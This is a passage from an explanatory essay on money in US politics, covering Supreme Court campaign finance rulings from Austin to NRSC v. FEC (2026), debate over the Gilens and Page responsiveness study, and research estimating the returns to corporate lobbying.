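Pluralists can point to the many environmental and consumer groups that appeared after Olson wrote, and to the fact that households have votes, which an ambitious politician can win by taking up a cause nobody has organised. Both points are fair, and they explain why diffuse interests sometimes win on subjects that make the news, but they help less with an obscure clause in a rule on solvents. Hall and Deardorff agree that public-interest groups can influence legislators, but deny that this cancels out the influence of business, which dominates federal lobbying. Their model also predicts that opposing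 lobbyists will rarely compete for the same legislator, since each works with existing allies, so members of Congress may hear mostly from one side. The pluralist defence is strongest when a policy hurts another organised industry.

### Companies as groups of citizens

People do not lose their rights when they act together. Churches, newspapers, charities and campaign groups are often corporations, and few people would let the state silence them for that reason. If ten shopkeepers may each buy an advert, it seems odd to stop them from forming a company and buying one together.

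The two main objections are that the state gives companies special powers, and that the shareholders whose money a company spends may disagree with its politics. Both came up in the Supreme Court's *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce* (1990). The chamber, a nonprofit corporation with more than 8,000 members, three quarters of them businesses, wanted to buy a newspaper advert for a candidate for the state legislature. Michigan law made it a felony to pay for the advert from general funds instead of a separate fund that the chamber's members and their associates had chosen to support. The Court upheld the law six to three.

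Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, based his argument on the state's role in creating corporate wealth. The law gives companies perpetual life, favourable rules for building up assets, and limited liability, which protects owners' personal property from the company's debts. These advantages help a company attract investment, but its wealth reflects the economic decisions of investors and customers, not public support for its politics. Marshall concluded that a state may prevent the economic advantages it grants from becoming political ones.

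Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He pointed out that governments also give people tax breaks, contracts and cash, and may not make them give up political speech in return. He argued that great wealth is no better a reason to restrict speech, unless the state could also forbid rich individuals to endorse candidates. He thought the majority had combined two bad arguments in the hope of making a good one. He asked why the law covered small companies if the problem was large treasuries, and why a billionaire could still spend out of all proportion to public support for his views.

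Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the majority, emphasised the people whose money pays for the speech. A small business might join the chamber for its group insurance and seminars without wanting to support its candidates, and might stay for them even if it disliked the chamber's politics. Olson thought large groups needed private benefits like these. They keep the chamber together, but they also make its size a poor guide to its members' opinions.

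Scalia answered that shareholders accept that managers will do whatever lawfully makes money, including things the shareholders find offensive, and that they can sell their shares if they object. Michigan also let companies take any political position that did not support or oppose a candidate, so its law gave shareholders only limited protection from political spending they disagreed with.

His reply works better for someone who picks her own shares than for someone whose pension fund picks them. The pension saver may not know which companies she owns, and expecting her to change jobs to escape their politics is asking a lot. But he is right that the Michigan law protected her poorly. Requiring shareholders to approve political budgets would address her complaint more directly and still let companies speak when their owners agreed.

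The argument that states may limit companies' political spending because they grant companies their powers is harder to dismiss than Scalia acknowledged. Individuals keep their rights whatever benefits they receive, but a company exists and has powers only through the law. Montana and Hawaii have recently based laws on that idea. However, the argument justifies limits only on companies, and their founders could still spend their own fortunes. Anyone concerned about equal influence has as much reason to limit the founders' spending.

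### Free speech

Equalising political speech requires someone to decide how much is too much. Legislators would hold that power, and they have an interest in keeping their seats and hearing less from their critics. They could set the limit just below what a challenger needs, or write exemptions for their friends. In *Austin*, Scalia argued that the First Amendment, which bars Congress from restricting freedom of speech, rests on the view that governments cannot be trusted to make political debate fair.

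The usual reply is that a limit can be neutral. A chairman who gives each speaker five minutes silences nobody, and Rawls would have allowed only limits that apply regardless of what people say. British parties fight lively campaigns under spending caps. But it is reasonable to worry that lawmakers will set limits that favor themselves. At Britain's 2024 election, a large party could spend more than 30 times as much as an outside group, under laws that the parties in Parliament wrote. Even if a cap can be neutral, voters need some protection from the people who set it. An independent commission and a generous limit would provide much of that protection. American courts have been less willing to accept spending limits.

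#### *Buckley* (1976)

Congress tightened federal election law in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Senate investigators had found that President Nixon's aides got dairy producers to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced higher milk subsidies. The law barred anyone from giving a candidate more than $1,000 per election, or from independently spending more than $1,000 a year for or against one. It also capped campaigns' total spending and the amount candidates could spend of their own money.

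In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court kept the limits on contributions and struck down the limits on spending. It reasoned that a contribution expresses support for a candidate, and that increasing its size adds little to that expression. Spending pays for the speech itself, so a cap reduces how many issues people can discuss, how deeply they can discuss them and how many people they can reach. The Court also considered contributions more dangerous, because a large gift can be made in exchange for an official act (a quid pro quo). An advert that the candidate never asked for helps him less, and may even hurt him.

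The law's defenders also argued that the caps would give citizens more equal influence over elections. The Court answered that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". A later appeals court opinion, reproduced in Election Judgments, called that statement perhaps the most important sentence in the Court's campaign finance rulings.

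The Court treated preventing corruption and promoting equality differently because of what each aim would let the government restrict. A bribe is wrong whatever the donor's views, and a limit on large gifts leaves him free to say anything he likes to the public. A rule that aims at equality restricts speech because it reaches too many people. Such a rule has no obvious stopping point, since newspapers and celebrities also reach far more people than most citizens do. The Court did not object to equality itself, and it upheld public funding for presidential campaigns, which added to debate without restricting anyone's speech.

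The Court also doubted that spending caps would make elections fairer. It reasoned that a low cap could hurt a challenger whom few voters have heard of, and that if no donor can give much, the candidate who raises the most will usually be the one with the most support. The second argument made sense for campaigns that depended on $1,000 gifts, but it doesn't apply to a super PAC with a handful of donors.

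#### *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* (2010)

*Austin* was an exception to this reasoning because it allowed a limit on independent spending by corporations. Marshall denied that he was equalising anyone's influence and called the effect of corporate treasuries a different type of corruption. Scalia replied that the Court could condemn almost anything by calling it corrosive.

Twenty years later, the Court adopted Scalia's position. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a critical film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on demand during the 2008 primaries. A federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts close to an election. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four and overruled *Austin*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation.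 If it could, he argued, it could also silence the companies that own newspapers and television stations. He added that independent spending does not give rise to corruption or its appearance. The Court left disclosure rules in place.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that Congress had placed special limits on corporate campaign spending since 1907, and that the majority had rejected "a century of history". His point about history is strong, but it doesn't answer the billionaire objection. Kennedy's claim about corruption is more open to doubt, because a candidate can learn who paid for helpful adverts and feel grateful even if the two never discussed them.

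Two months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court extended its logic in *SpeechNow*. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently, so the government may not limit them. The ruling, which the Supreme Court never reviewed, made super PACs possible.

#### *NRSC v. FEC* (2026)

On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule its 2001 decision upholding limits on what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. The limits at issue ranged from $65,300 for most House races to about $32 million for a presidential race. The Trump administration agreed that they were unconstitutional, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend them.

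Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion states the modern doctrine that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption or its appearance. It may not do so to cut the cost of campaigns, equalize electoral opportunities, or reduce the influence and access that donors gain. Kavanaugh drew on *McCutcheon*, a 2014 case in which Chief Justice John Roberts described gratitude and access as part of democracy, because constituents support candidates who share their views and expect those candidates to respond.

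One remaining argument for the limits was that a donor who wanted to buy a favour could give a large sum to the party, which could then spend it on the candidate. Kavanaugh called this argument serious but thought that other rules dealt with it. The law still caps gifts to candidates, counts a gift to a party as a gift to the candidate if the donor directs it to him, and requires parties to publish their donors. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates, and that there was no evidence of donors there using parties to buy favours. He also thought the old limits had weakened parties compared with super PACs and other outside groups.

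Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied with the example of an invented presidential candidate, John Smith, who forms a joint fundraising committee with his national party and its 50 state parties. One donor can write the committee a single cheque for $551,300, made up of $7,000 for Smith's campaign, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties usually pass their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day. Until June 2026 the national party could spend little of this money on Smith's bills. Now it can pay for his adverts, rent and catering, so he can benefit from almost 80 times the $7,000 that the donor may give him directly.

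Kagan argued that the remaining rules would not stop a corrupt deal. The donor never has to tell the party to spend the money on Smith, because everyone already expects the party to do so. Disclosure would show the size of his cheque but not what Smith promised him for it. She also said that *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* were to blame if outside groups had become too strong.

Kagan's argument about how the money moves is stronger. Kavanaugh's evidence from the states carries some weight, but *Buckley* itself conceded that nobody can reliably measure how often donors buy favours. He also relies on the remaining rules being enforced, and the FEC had lacked the votes to enforce them for more than a year. He answered that poor enforcement is no excuse for restricting speech, which is reasonable as a principle but gives voters little protection in the meantime.

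The ruling does not let companies give money to candidates or coordinate their own adverts with them. Larkfield gains mainly through its executives, who can write the $551,300 cheques themselves. Few citizens could write such a cheque, but Kagan never argued that the limits made citizens more equal. She argued only about corruption, the one ground for such limits that the Court still accepts.

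## Does policy follow the wealthy and organised groups more than the average citizen?

The Supreme Court no longer accepts unequal influence as a reason to limit political money, but political scientists have tried to measure that influence. Most of them study responsiveness, meaning how closely policy changes follow what citizens, or a group of them, want.

The best-known data come from the American political scientist Martin Gilens. His team collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. Because surveys sort people into uneven income brackets, Gilens fitted a curve to the responses to each question to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. He dropped 84 proposals that the government had partly adopted. The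 government adopted 588 of the remaining 1,779, about a third.

If policy responds to a group, the proposals that the group likes more should pass more often.

### The Gilens and Page study

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used these data to compare three possible influences on policy. People at the 50th percentile stood for average citizens, and people at the 90th stood for economic elites. The third influence was organised interest groups. Gilens and Page took 43 of them, mostly from *Fortune* magazine's lists of Washington's most powerful lobbies, and added industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Researchers recorded whether each group favoured or opposed each proposal, and whether it did so strongly or only somewhat. The groups' overall alignment was

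ln(strongly for + ½ somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ somewhat against + 1)

Suppose six groups strongly favour a proposal, two somewhat favour it and one strongly opposes it. The score is ln 8 − ln 2, or about 1.39. The logarithms make each extra group on the same side count for less. The first strong supporter adds 0.69 if no other group favours the proposal, while a seventh would add only 0.12 in this example.

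Gilens and Page first related each influence to policy on its own, then put all three into one model.

| Influence | Coefficient alone | Coefficient in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A larger coefficient means the chance of adoption rises more steeply with support. In the joint model, a proposal's chance of passing rose from about 18 per cent when one in five affluent people favoured it to about 45 per cent when four in five did. The chance stayed near 30 per cent regardless of how many average citizens were in favour. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence, while average citizens have little or none. Several news outlets reported that America was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their result.

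Gilens and Page also separated business groups from mass-based groups, such as unions and the National Rifle Association, and found a larger coefficient for business groups. But in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) points out that the study included more business groups. When Gilens and Page adjusted for the number of groups, they found that a typical group of either kind had about the same influence.

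### What a coefficient near zero means

The joint model estimates whether proposals that average citizens liked more were more likely to pass, when support among the affluent and backing from interest groups were equal. The coefficient of 0.03 means they were hardly more likely to pass, if at all.

Average citizens may still often get what they want. Their views, taken alone, predict policy quite well because they mostly share the views of the affluent. Across the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between the two groups' support was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

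This overlap also makes it hard to tell whose views matter. Suppose a quarry owner and a town's average resident disagree on ten of the mayor's 100 decisions. Only those ten can help show whom the mayor listens to. If she sides with the owner on seven of them, she may favour the owner, but if she decided by coin toss, there would still be about a one in six chance of her siding with the owner at least seven times.

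Gilens and Page knew how strongly each group supported a proposal, not only which side it took. Their analysis therefore relied heavily on small differences in support, which polls measure badly. A loaded question, for example, can push rich and middle-income answers in the same direction. Gilens and Page estimated these shared errors from 116 sets of similar questions and corrected for them, which lowered the correlation between the two groups' preferences to 0.78. Without the correction, their model gave implausible results.

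If the correction is right, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The margin of error ran from about −0.13 to 0.19 for average citizens and from about 0.60 to 0.92 for the affluent. Bashir argued that these margins were misleading. In his simulations, average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, but the method still put it near zero in more than a fifth of trials.

Gilens replied that Bashir had built the result into his simulation. Bashir kept only about 5 per cent of the simulated datasets, those that resembled the real one in certain ways, and in most of these average citizens happened to matter less. When Gilens reran the simulation without that filter, and without a step that shrank all the coefficients, the method gave a result near zero less than 1 per cent of the time. Gilens seems to have the stronger argument. His reply shows that the method works when its assumptions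 hold, but it doesn't show that the correction for polling errors was the right size.

### Who wins when they disagree?

A simpler approach is to look only at the 185 proposals on which most average citizens took one side and most affluent people took the other. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the affluent got their way on 98 of these (53 per cent) and average citizens on 87 (47 per cent). Bashir reached the same figures. A split this even could easily arise by chance.

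However, "winning" includes blocking a change, and most proposals fail regardless of who supports them. The affluent wanted change more often than the middle did, so they lost many contests because Congress did nothing. Branham and colleagues' counts can also be used to compare how often each group's proposals passed.

| Proposal | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 | 37% |
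| Middle in favour, affluent against | 20 | 58 | 26% |

On this measure, the affluent have an advantage, although a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 11 if they had none. The cases also overlap. Bashir counted at least nine survey questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each recorded as a separate win for the affluent.

Branham and colleagues also classified policy changes as conservative or liberal where they could. Over 22 years, the affluent got 23 of these changes that middle-income people opposed, 15 conservative and eight liberal. One of the liberal changes was access to the abortion pill RU-486. Middle-income people got no conservative change that the affluent opposed. The affluent therefore moved policy to the right, but by less than one conservative change a year.

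The political scientist Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that middle-income people would do about as well even if politicians listened only to the affluent. He found that support in the two groups differed by ten percentage points or less on 82 per cent of the survey questions. On the rest, the groups still tended to rank proposals in a similar order. In one of his hypothetical examples, 72 per cent of middle-income people want more school funding and 52 per cent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 per cent of the affluent. A politician who followed either group would put school funding first.

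The same example shows a weakness in the argument. A higher minimum wage has majority support among middle-income people but not among the affluent, so under majority rule it matters a great deal which group politicians follow. Enns is more convincing when he compares income with party. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by more than ten points on 72 per cent of questions between 1999 and 2002, so switching from one party's supporters to the other's would change far more policies than switching between income groups.

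Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that Enns had confused influence with agreement. He and Page had already said that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but because of other people's influence. He added that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income citizens to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1 per cent of the data, and that treating the two groups equally would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

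A count of outcomes treats a major tax law and a minor trade measure as equal, so 20 outcomes could have small or large effects. Gilens's distinction between getting what one wants and having influence matters more for democratic equality. People who get what they want because richer people happen to agree with them do not have equal opportunity for influence, and Niko Kolodny would still consider them to be in an inferior position. But Gilens has to show that the middle lacks influence, which is hard to do when the groups agree.

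### A statistical trap

Gilens's earlier work had used a different method, which many later researchers copied. He kept only the proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten points, and measured the link between each group's preferences and policy separately. The coefficient was 0.02 for the poorest group, at the 10th percentile, and 0.46 for the affluent.

Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this method can produce such a gap even when both groups have equal influence. An example with invented numbers shows how.

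| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Among proposals that the affluent like more, the chance of passing rises by ten points as support among the poor grows. The same is true of proposals that the poor like more. But when a researcher combines the two sets of proposals, those with 30, 50 or 70 per cent support among the poor all pass 35 per cent of the time on average, so the poor seem to have no influence. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

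Enns tested the method on 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups had the same influence. It typically gave the poor a coefficient of −0.01 and the affluent 0.49, almost the same as Gilens's results. When he applied it to other groups in the real data, it suggested that government ignored Democrats and independents for two decades. Other researchers who used it had found that government ignored women, or even did the opposite of what they wanted, which is hard to believe because women are a majority of American voters.

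When Enns adjusted for proposals passing more often if the affluent like them more, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He warns against concluding from this that the groups have equal influence. In simulations where politicians listened only to the affluent, the adjusted method still gave the poor a positive coefficient, because the two groups' views are so similar.

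The invented table has the same ambiguity, because two different legislatures could produce its last column. One ignores the poor, and a proposal's chance of passing is ten points plus half the support among the affluent. In the other, the chance is five points plus a quarter of each group's support, with a bonus of ten points for proposals that the affluent like more. Enns concludes that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds to any particular income group. He has the same doubt about the joint model in the 2014 study, because its results change with the size of the correction for polling errors, and he thinks Gilens and Page made that correction too large.

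Proposals with more support among the affluent than among the poor are likelier to pass than their overall popularity would suggest. Enns thinks this may be because organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves favour the same proposals. He doubts that the pattern helps the affluent much, since it also applies to proposals that most of them oppose. In 1986, for instance, a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, had the support of only 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor.

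The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."*, accepts the criticism of the method but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much, since few people ever believed that ordinary voters had no influence. He is right that a tilt towards proposals the affluent prefer would still be a kind of inequality, though it would, as Enns argues, have a different cause. If business groups create the tilt, a two-teacher household at the 90th percentile of income has little more power over it than anyone else.

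The evidence about organised groups is stronger. Business groups' positions are almost uncorrelated with public opinion, so researchers can separate their effects. When Enns put the whole public into one model with interest groups, the coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups, all clearly above zero. The difference between the public and business was within the margin of error. Gilens and Page's critics have therefore weakened the claim that average citizens don't matter, but not the finding that policy tends to go the way organised business wants.

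### What the polls leave out

None of these studies measures the preferences of very rich people. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is about what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California. The biggest donors to the 2026 midterms are far richer. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they detected came from multimillionaires and billionaires. That may be true, but it is a guess, because national surveys include too few such people to estimate their views.

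Pollsters also ask mostly about proposals that politicians are already discussing. If donors keep an idea off the agenda, as Holt did with closing the quarry, the studies don't count it as a defeat for the public, so they probably understate the influence of the rich.

Answers to a poll can also be a poor guide to what people want. In the late 1990s about 70 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they favoured abolishing the estate tax, which falls on large inheritances. *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, reports that repeal ranked at the bottom when pollsters listed it among possible tax cuts, and that support disappeared when they set it against a popular benefit such as Medicare drug coverage. In Gilens's data, a question that asked only about repeal would make the repeal of 2001 look like a victory for the average citizen.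 The essay attributes it to a well-funded coalition that faced little resistance because most voters didn't care much either way.

Referendum votes avoid some of these problems. Enns describes a 2013 study by Brunner, Ross and Washington that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how people in the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals in referendums. It found no sign that poorer areas were worse represented. But the study covers only one state, where voters can overrule their legislators, which may make the legislators more careful.

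### Other democracies

Researchers have used Gilens's approach in countries where private money plays a smaller part in elections. In Norway, public subsidies provide most of the parties' income and the law bans political advertising on television. Dutch campaigns are also cheap by American standards. Yet Wouter Schakel's study of the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen's study of Norway both found that policy followed the preferences of richer citizens much more closely than those of poorer ones. *Not Just Money*, by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, found a similar pattern in Germany.

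Other work finds smaller differences. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared opinion and policy across many countries and found that the rich had a slight advantage. Enns lists a 2024 systematic review of the literature by Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard among the studies in which the gap between income groups varies with the place, the party in power and the type of policy. In these studies, policy sometimes follows the views of middle-income or even poor people more closely.

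If the large gaps in Norway and the Netherlands are real, unlimited campaign spending cannot be the only cause of unequal responsiveness. Investors can threaten to leave Norway as well as the United States, for instance. An American law that copied Norway's campaign finance rules might therefore leave much of the inequality in place. Money could still do harm in the United States, since two countries can have the same problem for different reasons.

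But the European results may not be real. Schakel and Mathisen both restricted analyses to proposals on which income groups disagreed, the step Enns criticises. Several cross-national studies instead include the difference between the groups' support as a separate predictor, but Enns argues that this doesn't solve the problem either. The argument from Norway that campaign money isn't the cause of unequal influence relies on much the same method that made average Americans look powerless, so neither result is secure if Enns is right.

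### Is money the cause?

Even a reliable gap between income groups could have several explanations. Poorer citizens vote less often, so politicians have less reason to please them. Legislators are mostly well educated and well paid, so they may share the opinions of affluent voters without any pressure from them. Gelman suggests another explanation, based on his research on American elections, which found that the political differences between Republican and Democratic states follow the views of richer voters more closely than those of poorer voters. Politicians' positions could therefore match the views of their richer constituents because of where people live, even if politicians never listened to the rich in particular.

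These explanations partly involve money. In SSN (2013), a forum on money in politics by the Scholars Strategy Network, the political scientist Nicholas Carnes argues that the cost of running for office keeps most Americans off the ballot. Page adds that the need to raise money filters out politicians with certain views, including popular views. If they are right, a legislature may share the opinions of the affluent partly because people with other opinions couldn't afford to run. Researchers who treat legislators' class as a rival explanation to money would then underestimate money's effect.

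Gilens's data cannot separate these causes, because they contain no record of who spent what on each proposal. The interest-group scores come closest, but record only which side a group took, not how it exerted pressure. AARP, with millions of older members, would count the same as a drug industry with hundreds of lobbyists. Researchers have to follow particular companies, lobbyists and donors to find out what effect the money itself has.

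## What do companies gain from lobbying?

Estimates of what companies gain from lobbying vary widely. A study of one tax break put the return at more than $220 for every dollar spent, while the largest study of Washington lobbying found that the richer side of a dispute won only about half the time. If lobbying reliably returned $220 per dollar, nearly every company would do it, but *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, a research review by de Figueiredo and Richter (2013), reports that only about one in ten publicly traded American companies lobbies on its own behalf. Yet companies spend billions of dollars a year on lobbying, which would be odd if money made no difference.

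### The 2004 tax holiday

In the early 2000s the United States taxed companies' foreign profits at up to 35 per cent, but only when they brought the money home, so many companies left it abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 gave them a limited time to bring it back at a rate of no more than 5.25 per cent. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) could measure the benefit of the lower rate because companies had to disclose in their audited accounts how much they brought home.

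A paper that studied 476 companies found that 93 had lobbied for a tax holiday. Those 93 spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or $221 for each dollar spent, according to figures from the paper quoted in *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009). The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) reports that the drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion. Stephen Mazza told the newspaper that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

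The main problem is that the study looks at a campaign that succeeded and leaves out the money companies spent lobbying for tax breaks that Congress rejected. This selection bias makes lobbying look like a better investment than it is on average.

The calculation also attributes the whole saving to lobbying, although the holiday might have passed without it. Congress had other reasons to cut corporate taxes in 2004. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and the European Union had begun to impose tariffs that rose every month until Congress repealed the subsidy. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and politicians facing an election were looking for ways to spend it. The saving also includes tax that companies would never have paid, since they could have left their profits abroad.

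*Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) tried to remove some of the bias in the earlier estimate. It counted only the increase in each company's political spending from 2001–02 to 2003–04. It also used a factor meant to affect how much a company lobbied without directly affecting how much money it brought home. This was the ideology of the member of Congress who had received the most from the company's PAC over the years, on the reasoning that a company with a very conservative ally would need to lobby less for a tax cut. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying went with $32.35 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier estimate.

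Chen and colleagues designed their method to give an upper limit, because companies may also have benefited from lobbying in earlier years. Even the $32 estimate is hard to interpret, because the law offered the same low rate to everyone, and it isn't clear how a company's own lobbying could have raised its saving above that of a similar company that didn't lobby. The estimate also still comes from a law that passed, so it leaves out lobbying for laws that failed.

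### Ninety-eight issues

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change* by choosing issues before anyone knew how they would end. They drew organisations at random from lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to a public health programme's pay rates for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

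Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years. After four years, it had changed significantly on 27, modestly on 13 and not at all on 58.

Baumgartner and colleagues then grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not they worked together, and checked, for each resource, how often the side with more of it won.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
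|---|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 31 | 45% |

None of these shares differs from 50 per cent by more than chance could explain. Even a well-funded and popular campaign can fail. In 2000 telephone companies wanted to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills, first imposed during the Spanish–American War of 1898. Nearly 100 groups supported them and nobody organised against them. The House passed the bill with only two votes against, but the Senate never found time for it. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and the proposal was dropped.

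Money predicts so little partly because rich groups often work alongside poor ones. Drug companies, for instance, joined AIDS activists in asking for more public money for medicines. Rich groups also attract rich opponents, so one side had a large advantage on only 19 issues. The richer side wanted change on 12 of these and got it on five, about the same rate as for all issues. It opposed change on the other seven and succeeded on six.

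These numbers are small, but a statistical model of all the issues also found that money helps somewhat. Moving challengers from a poor position to a strong one, relative to their opponents, raised their chance of winning some change within two years from 17 to 32 per cent. For defenders of existing policy, it raised the chance of success from 76 to 94 per cent. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers. The president's position mattered more. If the administration wanted change, defenders' chance of holding out for two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent.

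Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed unions, but only nine of 16 against coalitions that included citizen groups.

These results seem to conflict with Gilens and Page, who found that policy tends to go the way that organised business wants. The reason may be that Gilens and Page counted how many important groups took each side, whatever they spent. An industry can get its way because officials already agree with it or fear for jobs, in which case its lobbying budget would be a poor measure of its power. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests instead that a small, entrenched top tier of lobbies gets its way, while the total resources of all groups cancel out. This seems less likely, because Baumgartner and colleagues tested something close to it and found that a side was no more likely to win if it included groups from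 *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbies. Groups on that list opposed each other on 17 issues.

### A small chance of a large prize

Lobbying can have a tiny effect on the law and still be a good investment. Kang (2015) shows this in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, a study of the 538 energy policies that appeared in bills in the Congress of 2007–08, only 45 of which became law. Kang tracked policies rather than bills because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill, then passed as part of the 2008 bank rescue law.

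Lobbying reports show a company's total spending but not how much went to each policy, so Kang inferred this with a model. The model treats the energy industry as four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. It assumes that each coalition knows what a policy is worth to it and what the others are likely to do, and keeps spending until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar.

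On average, lobbying by all sides changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only about 0.05 percentage points. Opposing efforts cancelled out about 20 per cent of the effect on policies that both sides lobbied. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so the average return was between 137 and 152 per cent. A coalition could expect a profit of roughly $1.40 on each dollar it spent.

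An invented bill shows how the same lobbying can seem wildly profitable or useless. Suppose Congress is considering a tax credit for solvent recycling that would be worth $600 million to Larkfield Chemicals. The bill has an 8 per cent chance of passing. If Larkfield spends $300,000 on lobbying, the chance rises to 8.12 per cent. Its expected profit is

(change in the chance of passing × value of the bill) − cost of lobbying

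which is 0.0012 × $600 million − $300,000, or $420,000. That is a return of 140 per cent.

| How a researcher might judge the lobbying | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the bill passes, then divide its value by the cost | $600m ÷ $0.3m | $2,000 per dollar |
| Compare how often bills pass with and without lobbying | 8.12% against 8% | No visible difference |
| Multiply the value by the change in the odds | $0.72m ÷ $0.3m | $2.40 per dollar |

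Alexander and colleagues' method resembles the top row, and Baumgartner and colleagues' is closer to the middle row. With 98 bills like this, about eight would pass whether or not Larkfield lobbied. A researcher would need roughly 800,000 bills with lobbying and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference in how often they pass.

The example also helps explain why large companies do most of the lobbying. If the credit were worth only $60 million to a smaller rival, the same change in the odds would be worth $72,000 to it, and a $300,000 campaign would lose money.

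Kang's model assumes that companies lobby only when they expect to profit, so a positive return is partly built in, and the data mainly help to show how large it is. The margins of error are also wide, from about 70 to 320 per cent across the coalitions. The values that companies put on policies are estimates too, but one comparison supports them. The model values a policy aimed at renewable energy at $770 million on average to the renewable energy coalition, close to the $736 million average for 27 policies with published budgets, mostly for renewables.

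Kang also warns that the results don't mean a ban on lobbying would leave laws unchanged. The study begins once a policy is in a bill, so it misses lobbying that puts ideas into bills or keeps them out. It covers one industry and one Congress, and may not apply to the largest lobbying fights. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the 2009 climate bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions, and estimated that lobbying cut its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That is more than 200 times the average effect Kang found. Their estimate also depends on a model, but lobbying would plausibly matter more when companies put so much effort into a single bill.

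Investors seem to think lobbying is valuable to companies. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* looks at share prices around the passage of a 2007 law that tightened the rules on lobbyists. The more a company spent on lobbying relative to its size, the worse its shares did. But investors can be wrong, and some may have worried about bad publicity.

### Connections

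Companies that lobby are partly buying access to particular people. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) follows lobbyists who used to work for a senator and finds that their revenue fell by 24 per cent when the senator left office. The fall was immediate, and larger if the senator had sat on powerful committees. The average loss was $177,000, according to LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*, and revenue had not recovered several years later.

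A lobbyist's knowledge of tax law does not change when her old boss loses an election, so the 24 per cent fall in her revenue suggests that clients had been paying for the connection. The other 76 per cent could reflect expertise, but it could also come from other contacts.

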